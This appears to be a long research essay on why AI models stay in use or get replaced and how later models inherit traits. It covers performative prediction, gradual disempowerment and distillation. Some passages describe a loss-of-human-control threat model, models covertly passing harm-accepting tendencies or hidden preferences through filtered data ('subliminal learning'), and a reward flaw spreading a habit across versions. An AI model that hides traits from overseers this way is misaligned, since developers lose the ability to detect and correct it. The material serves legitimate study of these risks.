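Software can make a particular model easier to replace. TecAdmin advises developers to store the model's name in a single setting, so that changing models means editing only one line. Firms that send all their requests through a common interface can change models whenever a better one appears, or let an AI agent choose one for each task. *C* in the replacement rule is then small, so even a modest improvement is enough to displace the old model. This counts heavily against the idea that models will become entrenched inside organisations.

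Easy switching between models can still strengthen a company. OpenAI recommends only its own models as replacements for those it retires, and Google automatically redirects requests for some retired models to newer Google ones. A customer who does nothing stays with the same supplier. The supplier's next model therefore starts with many users regardless of its merit, solely because of its place in the company's range.

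A trait can also outlast the model that made it popular. OpenAI said that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including changes to personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. If OpenAI's account is right, these users had a more lasting influence on how its models behave than on which model it keeps. The trait carried over only partly, since some of them found GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI also deliberately offered more warmth in response to requests, so this is closer to product design than to unnoticed selection.

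### Lost skills and gradual disempowerment

A firm that has dismissed its translators can switch from one translation model to another in a day, but it may need years to stop using such models. Its staff have lost practice, and fewer people may have trained for the job. Researchers can measure this loss of skill by testing how well people work without AI before and after a period of routine use, and comparing their results with those of similar people who never had it. The loss does not favour any particular model, because any competent one can do the work.

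*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of dependence could cause humanity to lose its influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The paper observes that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. For example, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content.

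If AI does the work, this second source of influence weakens. People earn less from labour and so have less influence as consumers, and a state that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens. Losses in one area can also make it harder to resist losses in another, as when companies use wealth from automation to influence policy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an irreversible loss of human control, and possibly in extinction.

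They argue that selection among firms would keep people from stopping the process. Firms that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive, and will lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI. Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which makes the expectation more likely to come true. In terms of the replacement rule, this reduces the gain from returning to human work and raises the cost of doing so.

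Much of this adoption would happen because firms judge that the AI does the job better or more cheaply. Dependence matters later, if the system gets worse or its price rises. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for each unit of text a customer sends. A firm that can no longer do the work itself can't go back to using its staff, but it can switch to a cheaper model, such as the one TecAdmin suggests. Competition between AI suppliers therefore limits what each can charge, even to customers who cannot do without AI.

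One objection to the larger argument is that earlier automation did not have this result. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may eventually compete with people at nearly every cognitive task. The conclusion therefore depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

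If progress continues as assumed, the gain from replacing any particular model keeps growing, so the conditions that would make people most dependent on AI in general would also make each model easier to replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore gives little reason to expect models that promote their own use. But it suggests that people may become less able to select among AI systems. A firm that can no longer do a job itself may also lose the ability to tell whether an AI system is doing it well.

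### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

Several times in the history of life, separate organisms have come to reproduce as one. Complex cells, for example, arose when two kinds of microbe merged. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey extends the idea of dependence and argues that people and AI systems could go through a similar transition without anyone intending it.

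Rainey argues that selection can act on a pair before it reproduces as a unit if something outside the pair imposes the necessary conditions. He describes an experiment in which researchers put mixtures of a red and a green strain of bacteria into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the surviving communities still contained both strains, because selection on whole communities had overridden the green strain's faster growth. When the researchers chose the 30 at random instead, the green strain took over.

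For people and AI, the outside structure would be a society that required everyone to carry an AI device and copied the algorithms from parents' devices to their children's. Pairs of people and devices would then differ, and children's pairs would resemble their parents'. If some pairs also left more children than others, Lewontin's three conditions would hold. Rainey expects selection to make each person and device more dependent on each other, until the arrangement no longer needed outside enforcement.

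Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 paper, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the paper, lists three early signs of such a change. AI already influences whom people meet and what jobs they get, people and AI systems shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. The summary calls the idea speculative. Hochberg adds that the change need not be threatening, since many transitions in the history of life involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms.

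These signs are evidence of dependence but not of the heredity that the argument needs. Children do not inherit their parents' AI systems at present. They and their friends use whatever companies offer when they grow up. If a human generation lasts 25 years and a model lasts one, models are replaced about 25 times in a generation, and each replacement reaches millions of families at once. This leaves little lasting difference between families' AI systems for selection to act on. A personal assistant that kept its memory and habits through every change of model, and that parents passed on to their children, would come closer to what Rainey describes. A government or company could also arrange such inheritance deliberately, and Rainey warns that people could use this power for malevolent ends.

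## Systems that shape the data on which they are judged and retrained

A system's outputs can change the evidence by which people judge it, and this can keep it in use even if nobody is attached to it and replacing it would be cheap. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling and the bank's records seem to confirm it. Other predictions are self-refuting, meaning that they help to prevent what they predict.

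### A prognosis that comes true

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months, and it uses a model to identify them. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

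Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy doesn't affect survival with slow-growing tumours but doubles it with fast-growing ones.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing (of 100) | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast-growing (of 100) | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors (of 200) | 110 | 90 |
| Correct forecasts | 65% | 75% |
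| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The forecast here is survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and death for those with fast-growing ones. The AUC, a standard measure in medicine, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more people die under the new policy, but both measures improve because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

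The formal result covers a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the relevant patient feature are all binary, and doctors treat patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. It assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that it now treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, some models harm a group of patients while their AUC stays the same or rises. If the model predicts a good outcome such as survival, and the treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall. The model is harmful if using it takes treatment away from a group that benefited from it.

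The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so more thorough testing before release would not have prevented the harm. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They have not extended the theorem to hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, which must be more common.

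Checking calibration, or whether predicted probabilities match what happens, would have caught the problem in the example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 per cent chance of survival, but only 20 per cent survived, so it was no longer calibrated. Researchers assess calibration much less often than AUC, and the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent records. The retrained model would predict 20 per cent, the hospital would still withhold treatment, and 20 per cent would survive. The calibration check would no longer reveal the problem, and the new records would contain no sign that treatment could double survival.

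A version of this problem occurs in hospitals. *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*, a review of predicting recovery after bleeding in the brain, explains that if doctors withdraw care because a score predicts a poor outcome, the score looks more accurate and may gain influence over later decisions. The review says the size of this bias is hard to determine because some of these patients would have died anyway. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that if a model excludes a group of patients from artificial lung support because few of them survive, nobody finds out when the technology has improved enough to help them.

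### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues turned this kind of feedback into a general theory. They write *θ* for the settings of a model and D(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In ordinary machine learning the distribution is fixed, but here it depends on the model. If ℓ measures the error on one case *z*, a model is *performatively stable* when it has the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces:

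$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\ \ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining such a model on its own data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* when no other model would have a lower error after being deployed itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\ \ell(z;\theta)$$

The formulas differ only in which model produces the data. We can see why this matters by adapting Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. Suppose a video site predicts how often viewers will finish a video. Without the site's influence, viewers finish good videos 70 per cent of the time and poor ones 30 per cent of the time. The site promotes videos according to its predictions, which shifts the true rate by a quarter of the distance between the prediction and 50 per cent.

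If the site predicts that viewers will finish good videos 70 per cent of the time, they finish them 75 per cent of the time. The retrained model predicts 75 per cent, and the rate rises to 76.25 per cent. After a few more rounds, prediction and outcome match at about 76.7 per cent, and the model is stable. The optimal model, however, would predict 90 per cent. This would raise the rate to only 80 per cent, but the model's average squared error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because outcomes nearer to certainty are easier to predict. The figures for poor videos mirror these.

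Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe two ways for a model to reduce its error. *Learning* means fitting the data as they are, and *steering* means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. The exaggerating model's lower error comes entirely from steering.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The error function must curve upwards by at least γ, so that there is one best model for any given data. Its slope must change at a rate of at most β. The sensitivity of the data to the model, ε, must be below γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

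If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. For example, suppose an event happens exactly when the model gives it a probability below one half. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0.

When the conditions hold and the data respond only weakly, the stable and optimal models are close together, so a stable model is nearly as accurate as any model could be. But an accurate model can still lead to worse outcomes. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical patient whose risk of illness is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it. A score of 30 per cent could be stable if it led to mild treatment that left the risk at 30 per cent. The score would be exactly right, but the patient would be worse off than with full treatment, which would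 have lowered the risk to 10 per cent.

A company can't discover a better model just by studying the data from a stable one, because those data don't show what would happen under a different one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can shape events and still be computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which roughly means that no efficient test comparing the predictions with the outcomes would reveal a fault.

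### Patrols and crime records

The hospital's model changes what happens to patients, but other systems mainly change which events people record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a sampling feedback loop and notes that some groups may disappear from the data completely. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to direct patrols.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for one area and black for another. Every day, the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the area it represents and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

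In an urn model of predictive policing, if two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on how many balls each area had in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the areas are alike. If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second area. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give the second area only about 52 per cent.

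Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If the police give these reports the same weight as the crimes that officers find, the paper's formula gives the second area a share of about 54 per cent, so adding the reports removes most of the error. This works only if people report crime at the true rate in both areas, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

The police can correct the rest by discarding some of the records that patrols produce. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, they ignore 90 per cent of the crimes that officers find there and 10 per cent of those found in the other area. The number of new records from each area is then proportional to its crime rate, however patrols are divided.

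Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, estimates of drug use implied that the busier one should receive 56.7 per cent of patrols. The urn sent every patrol there when it used only the crimes that officers found, but the share settled near that figure once the correction was applied. The researchers also filtered the records that went into PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Its predictions then varied widely around the correct share. The method assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and it might not work if they search some areas harder than others.

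### When retraining recovers quality

In the urn, a one-point difference in crime rates grows until it determines the whole outcome. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves almost the opposite for systems in which each outcome is the sum of a part that depends on the deployed model and a part that does not, such as the quality of a video. He calls the second part the stable signal. If clicks depend 90 per cent on how a site ranks videos and 10 per cent on their quality, repeated retraining will still lead the site to rank them by quality.

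This works because quality affects the new data in every round, while an error in the first model persists only through the predictions that followed from it. The site must also keep its predictions from growing without limit, either by penalising large ones (regularisation) or by rescaling them to a fixed size each round. Convergence can be slow. With rescaling and a 90 per cent influence, Hardt's bound on the error falls by a tenth per round, so it takes about seven rounds to halve. A company that retrained once a year might replace the product before its predictions came to reflect quality.

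The two results are compatible because the systems estimate different things. Hardt's model estimates the average outcome for each kind of item, so the site can show some items more often without changing the estimates, provided it keeps showing all of them. The urn counts crimes without dividing by the number of patrols, so more patrols look like more crime. Discarding records in proportion to patrols is a way of doing that division.

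Hardt's claim about ranking also requires the model to influence all items equally. Suppose instead that video A's quality alone would keep viewers watching for 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds half a minute. Video B's quality would hold them for only 8 minutes, but each predicted minute adds 0.7. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 20 minutes for A and about 27 for B, so the site ranks the worse video higher. A large enough penalty restores the right order. With the penalty set to 1 in Hardt's formula for unequal influence, the predictions are 6.7 minutes for A and 6.2 for B.

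If a model's influence is constant, a company can measure it from two rounds of retraining. In the earlier example, the site's prediction rose from 70 to 75 per cent and then to 76.25. The second rise is a quarter of the first, so the influence is one quarter, and the company can work out that viewers would finish 70 per cent of the time without that influence. But the calculation can fail if tastes are also changing for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) develops a theory for this mixture of causes and studies when retraining can keep up with it.

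The people who supply the data may also differ from those the company hopes to reach. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and everyone who might join. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite. A company that tested the app only on existing users would then find its predictions accurate, even though they were wrong for the wider population.

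### Selection for steering, or a failure to remove it

Steering is a case of what Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. Ordinary retraining doesn't favour it, just as it didn't in their experiments. The video site's model stops at 76.7 per cent, short of 90. Retraining can still preserve an existing influence, as it did in the hospital. In terms of the Price equation, transmission fails to correct the fault, but this alone does not give the faulty model higher fitness.

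Live comparisons between models can favour steering, as the outer loop did in those experiments. If the video site tested the stable and exaggerating models on separate groups of users and kept the one with the lower error, it would keep the exaggerating one. If it chose by calibration instead, it would keep the stable one, because only the stable model's predictions match the outcomes.

Comparisons on past data can favour a model that is already in use. Suppose the hospital considers a rival model that correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 per cent chance of survival with radiotherapy. In the hospital's recent records, only 20 per cent of these patients survived. Unless the hospital accounts for the rival's assumption that patients would be treated, the rival looks much too optimistic and the retrained model looks perfect. The hospital then keeps its current model, although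 the rival could have led it to save 20 more in every 100 of these patients.

Recommendation systems have a similar problem because users can respond only to what the current system shows them. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) found that a very small number of frequently shown items distorted comparisons between models. Grouping the data to allow for this improved the agreement between the resulting model rankings and rankings from randomised data by 14 per cent on one dataset and 40 per cent on another. The standard evaluation method probably favours new models that recommend much the same items as the old one, though a poor match with the randomised rankings doesn't prove this.

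The hospital example meets all three conditions from the first section for the substantive kind of selection. The model gains later use that its quality does not justify, the records pass its fault on to its successors, and nobody intended this. But the example is invented, and the research on brain haemorrhage shows only that predictions can affect care, not that hospitals have kept inferior models for longer as a result. Most of the other evidence is proofs and simulations, which show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

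### Predictions that prevent themselves

Suppose a collision alarm warns 100 drivers who are about to crash, and 90 of them brake in time. A log that compares warnings with crashes would count those 90 warnings as false alarms. Retraining the alarm on this log would make it classify most such situations as safe and warn fewer drivers.

Useful medical models can score badly for the same reason. In a hypothetical example, a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk. Without treatment, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors start treating the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 15. The total halves from 50 to 25, but the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar outcomes. van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might withdraw a beneficial model because its AUC fell. They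 also show that a higher AUC can be a good or a bad sign, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome.

Developers of medical scores call this a score becoming a victim of its own success. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of SPARRA, which estimates the risk that people in Scotland will need emergency hospital care. Family doctors could see the previous version's scores and might have acted on them, so the data could understate the risk that patients would face without a score.

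Self-refuting predictions reduce a system's apparent accuracy, which makes it less likely to stay in use. This doesn't cancel the advantage that other systems get from self-fulfilling predictions. A hospital that kept whichever models looked most accurate could keep the harmful radiotherapy model and discard the useful heart model. It would avoid both mistakes by counting deaths and heart attacks instead, as long as it could tell how many there would have been without each model.

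### Randomised holdouts

The most direct way to find out is to withhold the system's output from some people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose choosing a random group of patients, called a holdout set, whose doctors receive no score. These patients would still get the best care available without one. Developers would train the next version only on these patients' records, which the current version has not affected.

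The main example is a score that predicts the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If developers retrained the score on all patients, it would rate these women as fairly low-risk, and doctors might stop giving aspirin to women who needed it. Retraining only on patients who were scored but not treated wouldn't solve this, because doctors had used the score to help decide whom to treat.

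Doctors are more likely to miss women in the holdout set who need aspirin. A larger set puts more women at this risk but makes the next score more accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm can grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3) for a population of size *N*, if developers also update the score more often in larger populations. With eight times as many patients, the harm is then about four times as great. If developers never update the score, or retrain it on everyone, the harm grows at least eightfold. The proof assumes that risks change gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better care. The second assumption did not hold for the radiotherapy model.

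A holdout set would reveal the harm in that case only if the hospital compared survival inside and outside it. If patients in the holdout set received radiotherapy as before, 40 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours would survive, compared with 20 per cent of such patients outside it. By the usual statistical standards, about 80 of these patients in each group would give the hospital a good chance of detecting the difference. But if the hospital used the holdout records only to retrain the model, the model would correctly go back to predicting 40 per cent survival, and the hospital would continue its harmful policy of withholding radiotherapy because that figure was still below its threshold.

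van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend trials that give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and then compare their patients' outcomes. The theory of performative prediction can't replace such a trial. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework compares deployed models only with each other and has no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it can't express whether deployment helped.

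Choosing doctors instead of patients also addresses a practical weakness of holdouts. Doctors who use a score every day may learn which patients it rates as high-risk and treat similar patients the same way when they have no score. The model would then influence the holdout records too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate doctors for the two groups, but this works only if the doctors without scores haven't already learned the model's patterns from earlier use.

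## What later systems inherit from earlier ones

A system can influence its successors through the records they learn from. The influence is more direct when developers build a new system from an earlier system's weights, outputs or training methods.

| Channel | What passes on | How faithfully | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the same weights | Everything the old model learned | Almost perfectly, except where new training changes it | The developer |
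| Adapted copies of open models | The same | The same at first, then as each adapter chooses | Whoever adapts the copy, but not the original developer |
| Distillation (training a model on another's outputs) | Skills, style and some hidden tendencies | Varies with the pair of models | The company training the new model and, in part, the one that sells access to the old |
| Synthetic training data | Habits in the examples that a model wrote | Habits can weaken or grow | The developer, by filtering |
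| Model-written text on the web | Whatever people publish | Hard to measure | Each developer, for its own models only |
| Training recipes and reward models | The pressure that produced a trait | Depends on what else changes | The developer |

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one trivial habit through several versions of a model. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. The increase continued with GPT-5.4, mainly among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of the word.

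OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks some of the answers containing these words then became training examples for later versions, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

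In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI then added a written instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that mentioning goblins brought users back, so this is probably not a self-promoting trait. It spread because training strengthened it between versions, which makes the transmission term of the Price equation positive. The case is good evidence that a habit can grow over several versions before anyone finds the cause. It is weaker evidence of how the habit was passed on, because OpenAI did not report training a version without the reused answers, which may have mattered less than the reward.

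### Copies of the same weights

A developer who continues training an existing model starts with an exact copy of it. The new version keeps all the behaviours that the further training doesn't change, including ones nobody has noticed.

Models differ in small habits, and each tends to repeat its own. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". A model that answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender" tends to do so again. Forty answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5 per cent of the time and its family 96 per cent of the time. Nearly half of the errors therefore picked another model in the same family, although there were 27 families. This suggests that related models share habits too minor for anyone to have selected, but it does not show whether those habits came through weights, data or training methods.

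When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can adapt a copy and pass it on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It uses the links between adapted models and their parents to build family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep.

Researchers measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, structured text listing details such as a model's licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each record, gave more weight to rare terms, and scored the similarity of each pair of records from 0 to 1. Related models were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. Random changes to each copy would have produced the opposite result, so developers must tend to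 change copies in the same direction.

| Trait | Direction of change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to permissive or copyleft ones |
| Languages | From many languages to few, and towards English |
| Documentation | To about half the length, with more automatically generated text |
| Task | From basic processing, through translating and generating text, to classification and reinforcement learning |

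Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata and documentation that developers publish about their models, but not the models' weights or behaviour. A developer can change a licence without changing the model, and sibling models may look alike partly because the same software fills in their records. The study therefore can't show whether a chatbot's manner survives ten rounds of adaptation.

The original developer of a model can't stop inheritance by recalling copies that people have downloaded, and the licence terms it attached to them often disappear. About 15 per cent of adapted models have a different licence from the model they were adapted from. If that rate held in every generation, only about half of the lines of descent would still have the original licence after four generations. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to include the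 agreement, which also restricts how people may use the model. When adapters change this licence, they most often replace it with one that has no such conditions.

### Tendencies in correct answers

In distillation, a new model, called the student, learns from the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, without copying its weights. Companies commonly use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and they choose which outputs to train on by quality.

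In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether training a model on another model's good answers can also pass on an attitude. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model, to differ in how readily they accepted a risk of harm to people to meet a business goal. Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only the correct answers and used them to train smaller models built on different base models.

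The two teachers differed by 31 percentage points in how often they avoided the harmful option in a set of business scenarios. Two of the students inherited most of this difference. Depending on which teacher's answers they learned from, Qwen2.5-7B's rate differed by 28 points and Granite-4.1-8B's by 23. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher from the Mistral family, the effect was weaker, and it almost vanished in Granite.

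Part of the signal lay in about 2 per cent of the positions in the answers, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words or parts of words. When training skipped these positions, the gap shrank by 64 per cent for Granite and 28 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with skipping the same number of random positions. Rewriting the answers with another model did not remove the effect and sometimes added that model's own tendencies. Later training to prefer safer choices made the students more careful, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often. A developer who looked only at the answers would have had no reason to reject them.

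### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a preference can pass through data that seems even less able to carry it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They use the remaining outputs to train a student that has the same base model but not the instruction about cats. They then ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

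*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a replication with the open model Qwen2.5-7B in which the student chose cats in 91.1 per cent of its responses. The untrained model chose them in 3.1 per cent, and a student whose teacher had no special preference chose them in 2.9 per cent. Training alone therefore didn't create the preference.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect for teachers and students that shared a base model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gives a possible explanation. Imitating a teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may behave alike even in ways the training text never shows. In that study, unsafe habits passed to students through filtered records of tasks, although copying the visible choices should have made the students more cautious.

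Other replications suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the model. It also mostly disappeared when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. In one set of runs, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent with matching instructions, but only to 12.9 per cent when the test had no instructions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and none for a more complex message such as "AI is superior to humans".

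A company that retrains all of a model's weights may therefore pass on little in this way. But Nief and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public.

More data can make a hidden preference clearer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tried to pass on preferences for 16 animals. The intended animal gained more than every alternative in 2 of the 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. A company that checked only a small sample of its data could miss a preference that the full dataset passes on.

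Dong and colleagues also found weaker and less consistent effects between families of models. They told a Qwen model that it was GPT, removed all model names from its outputs, and trained one of Google's Gemma models on them. After 100,000 examples, the Gemma model favoured GPT over the other identities, so a shared base model helps but isn't necessary. These experiments also used LoRA, so the objection about full training applies to them too.

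### Copying between rivals

A company can also distil a competitor's model by buying access to it and training its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

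Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in the claim, but some independent evidence fits it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to say which company's model had written a story or news article. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts by models from the eight other companies in the study, the leading models were right at most 35 per cent of the time. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

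The researchers suggest distillation as a possible cause. The models might also have named a famous company when they didn't recognise a style, but that wouldn't explain why they linked Kimi with Claude and Qwen with GPT.

A model's statements about its own identity are weaker evidence. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which misidentify their maker mostly name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), one of OpenAI's models became confused when researchers asked which version of Claude it was. A leading question or a well-known name may be enough to cause such a mistake.

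Training on model-written text from the web would leave traces similar to those of distillation. Alibaba's Qwen-Max, for example, has identified itself as Claude. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) attributes such confusion partly to distillation, but also describes it as likely that models absorb each other's outputs from public web pages. A model's use of another model's name or style therefore doesn't show whether it came from distillation or from web text.

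No company can keep its model's text off the web, because users publish it, but developers can filter the text they collect. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of texts that AI had written entirely, and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. But the best models missed about a fifth of the human texts that AI had rewritten or polished. Filtering is also expensive. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate as Gemini, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, or $27 million for a billion.

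### Rewards without the answers

Some of the requests that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek were for Claude to grade answers, which would let Claude serve as a reward model for training another system. Tang and Yen tested a similar arrangement, in which the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them. Granite avoided harm in 42.5 per cent of cases after training with the careful teacher's scores and in 33.4 per cent with the other teacher's, so a student can acquire a tendency from a teacher without seeing any of its text.

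Reusing a reward can restore a trait that developers have deleted, as can reusing a training recipe like the one behind GPT-4o. If OpenAI had filtered creature words out of the training data but kept the reward for the Nerdy personality, training could have made the model mention goblins again.

### Loss, copying and redesign

Inheritance through outputs alone can be too weak to sustain a trait. Suppose each generation learns only from the previous generation's answers and loses a quarter of the trait, roughly as Granite did. The trait then needs a fitness advantage of a third in every generation to keep its share, by the formula from the worked example, so an advantage of 6 per cent would be far too small. But the goblins became more common between versions without any known advantage in use, so the transmission term can be positive or negative, depending on how developers train the next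 model.

Copying between companies makes a trait harder to eliminate. If a rival had trained its model on conversations with the chatbot that ends its answers with hints, the rival's chatbot would keep the habit even if the original company removed it from its own. The rival would have the habit without having run the test that favoured it. Copying may also lose useful traits. Anthropic expects illicit copies of Claude to lack its safeguards. This is plausible because the prompts in the alleged campaigns were mainly about reasoning, coding and tool use, so the answers would have contained few refusals.

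Unlike organisms, AI systems can also change their ancestry completely in one generation. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match in one-word answers. Parikh stresses that this does not prove descent, and Writer has not named X5's base model. It says that X5's successor, Palmyra x6, is based on GLM-5.2, a model from another developer. If X5 came from Qwen, Writer kept the product's name but replaced the weights X5 had inherited.

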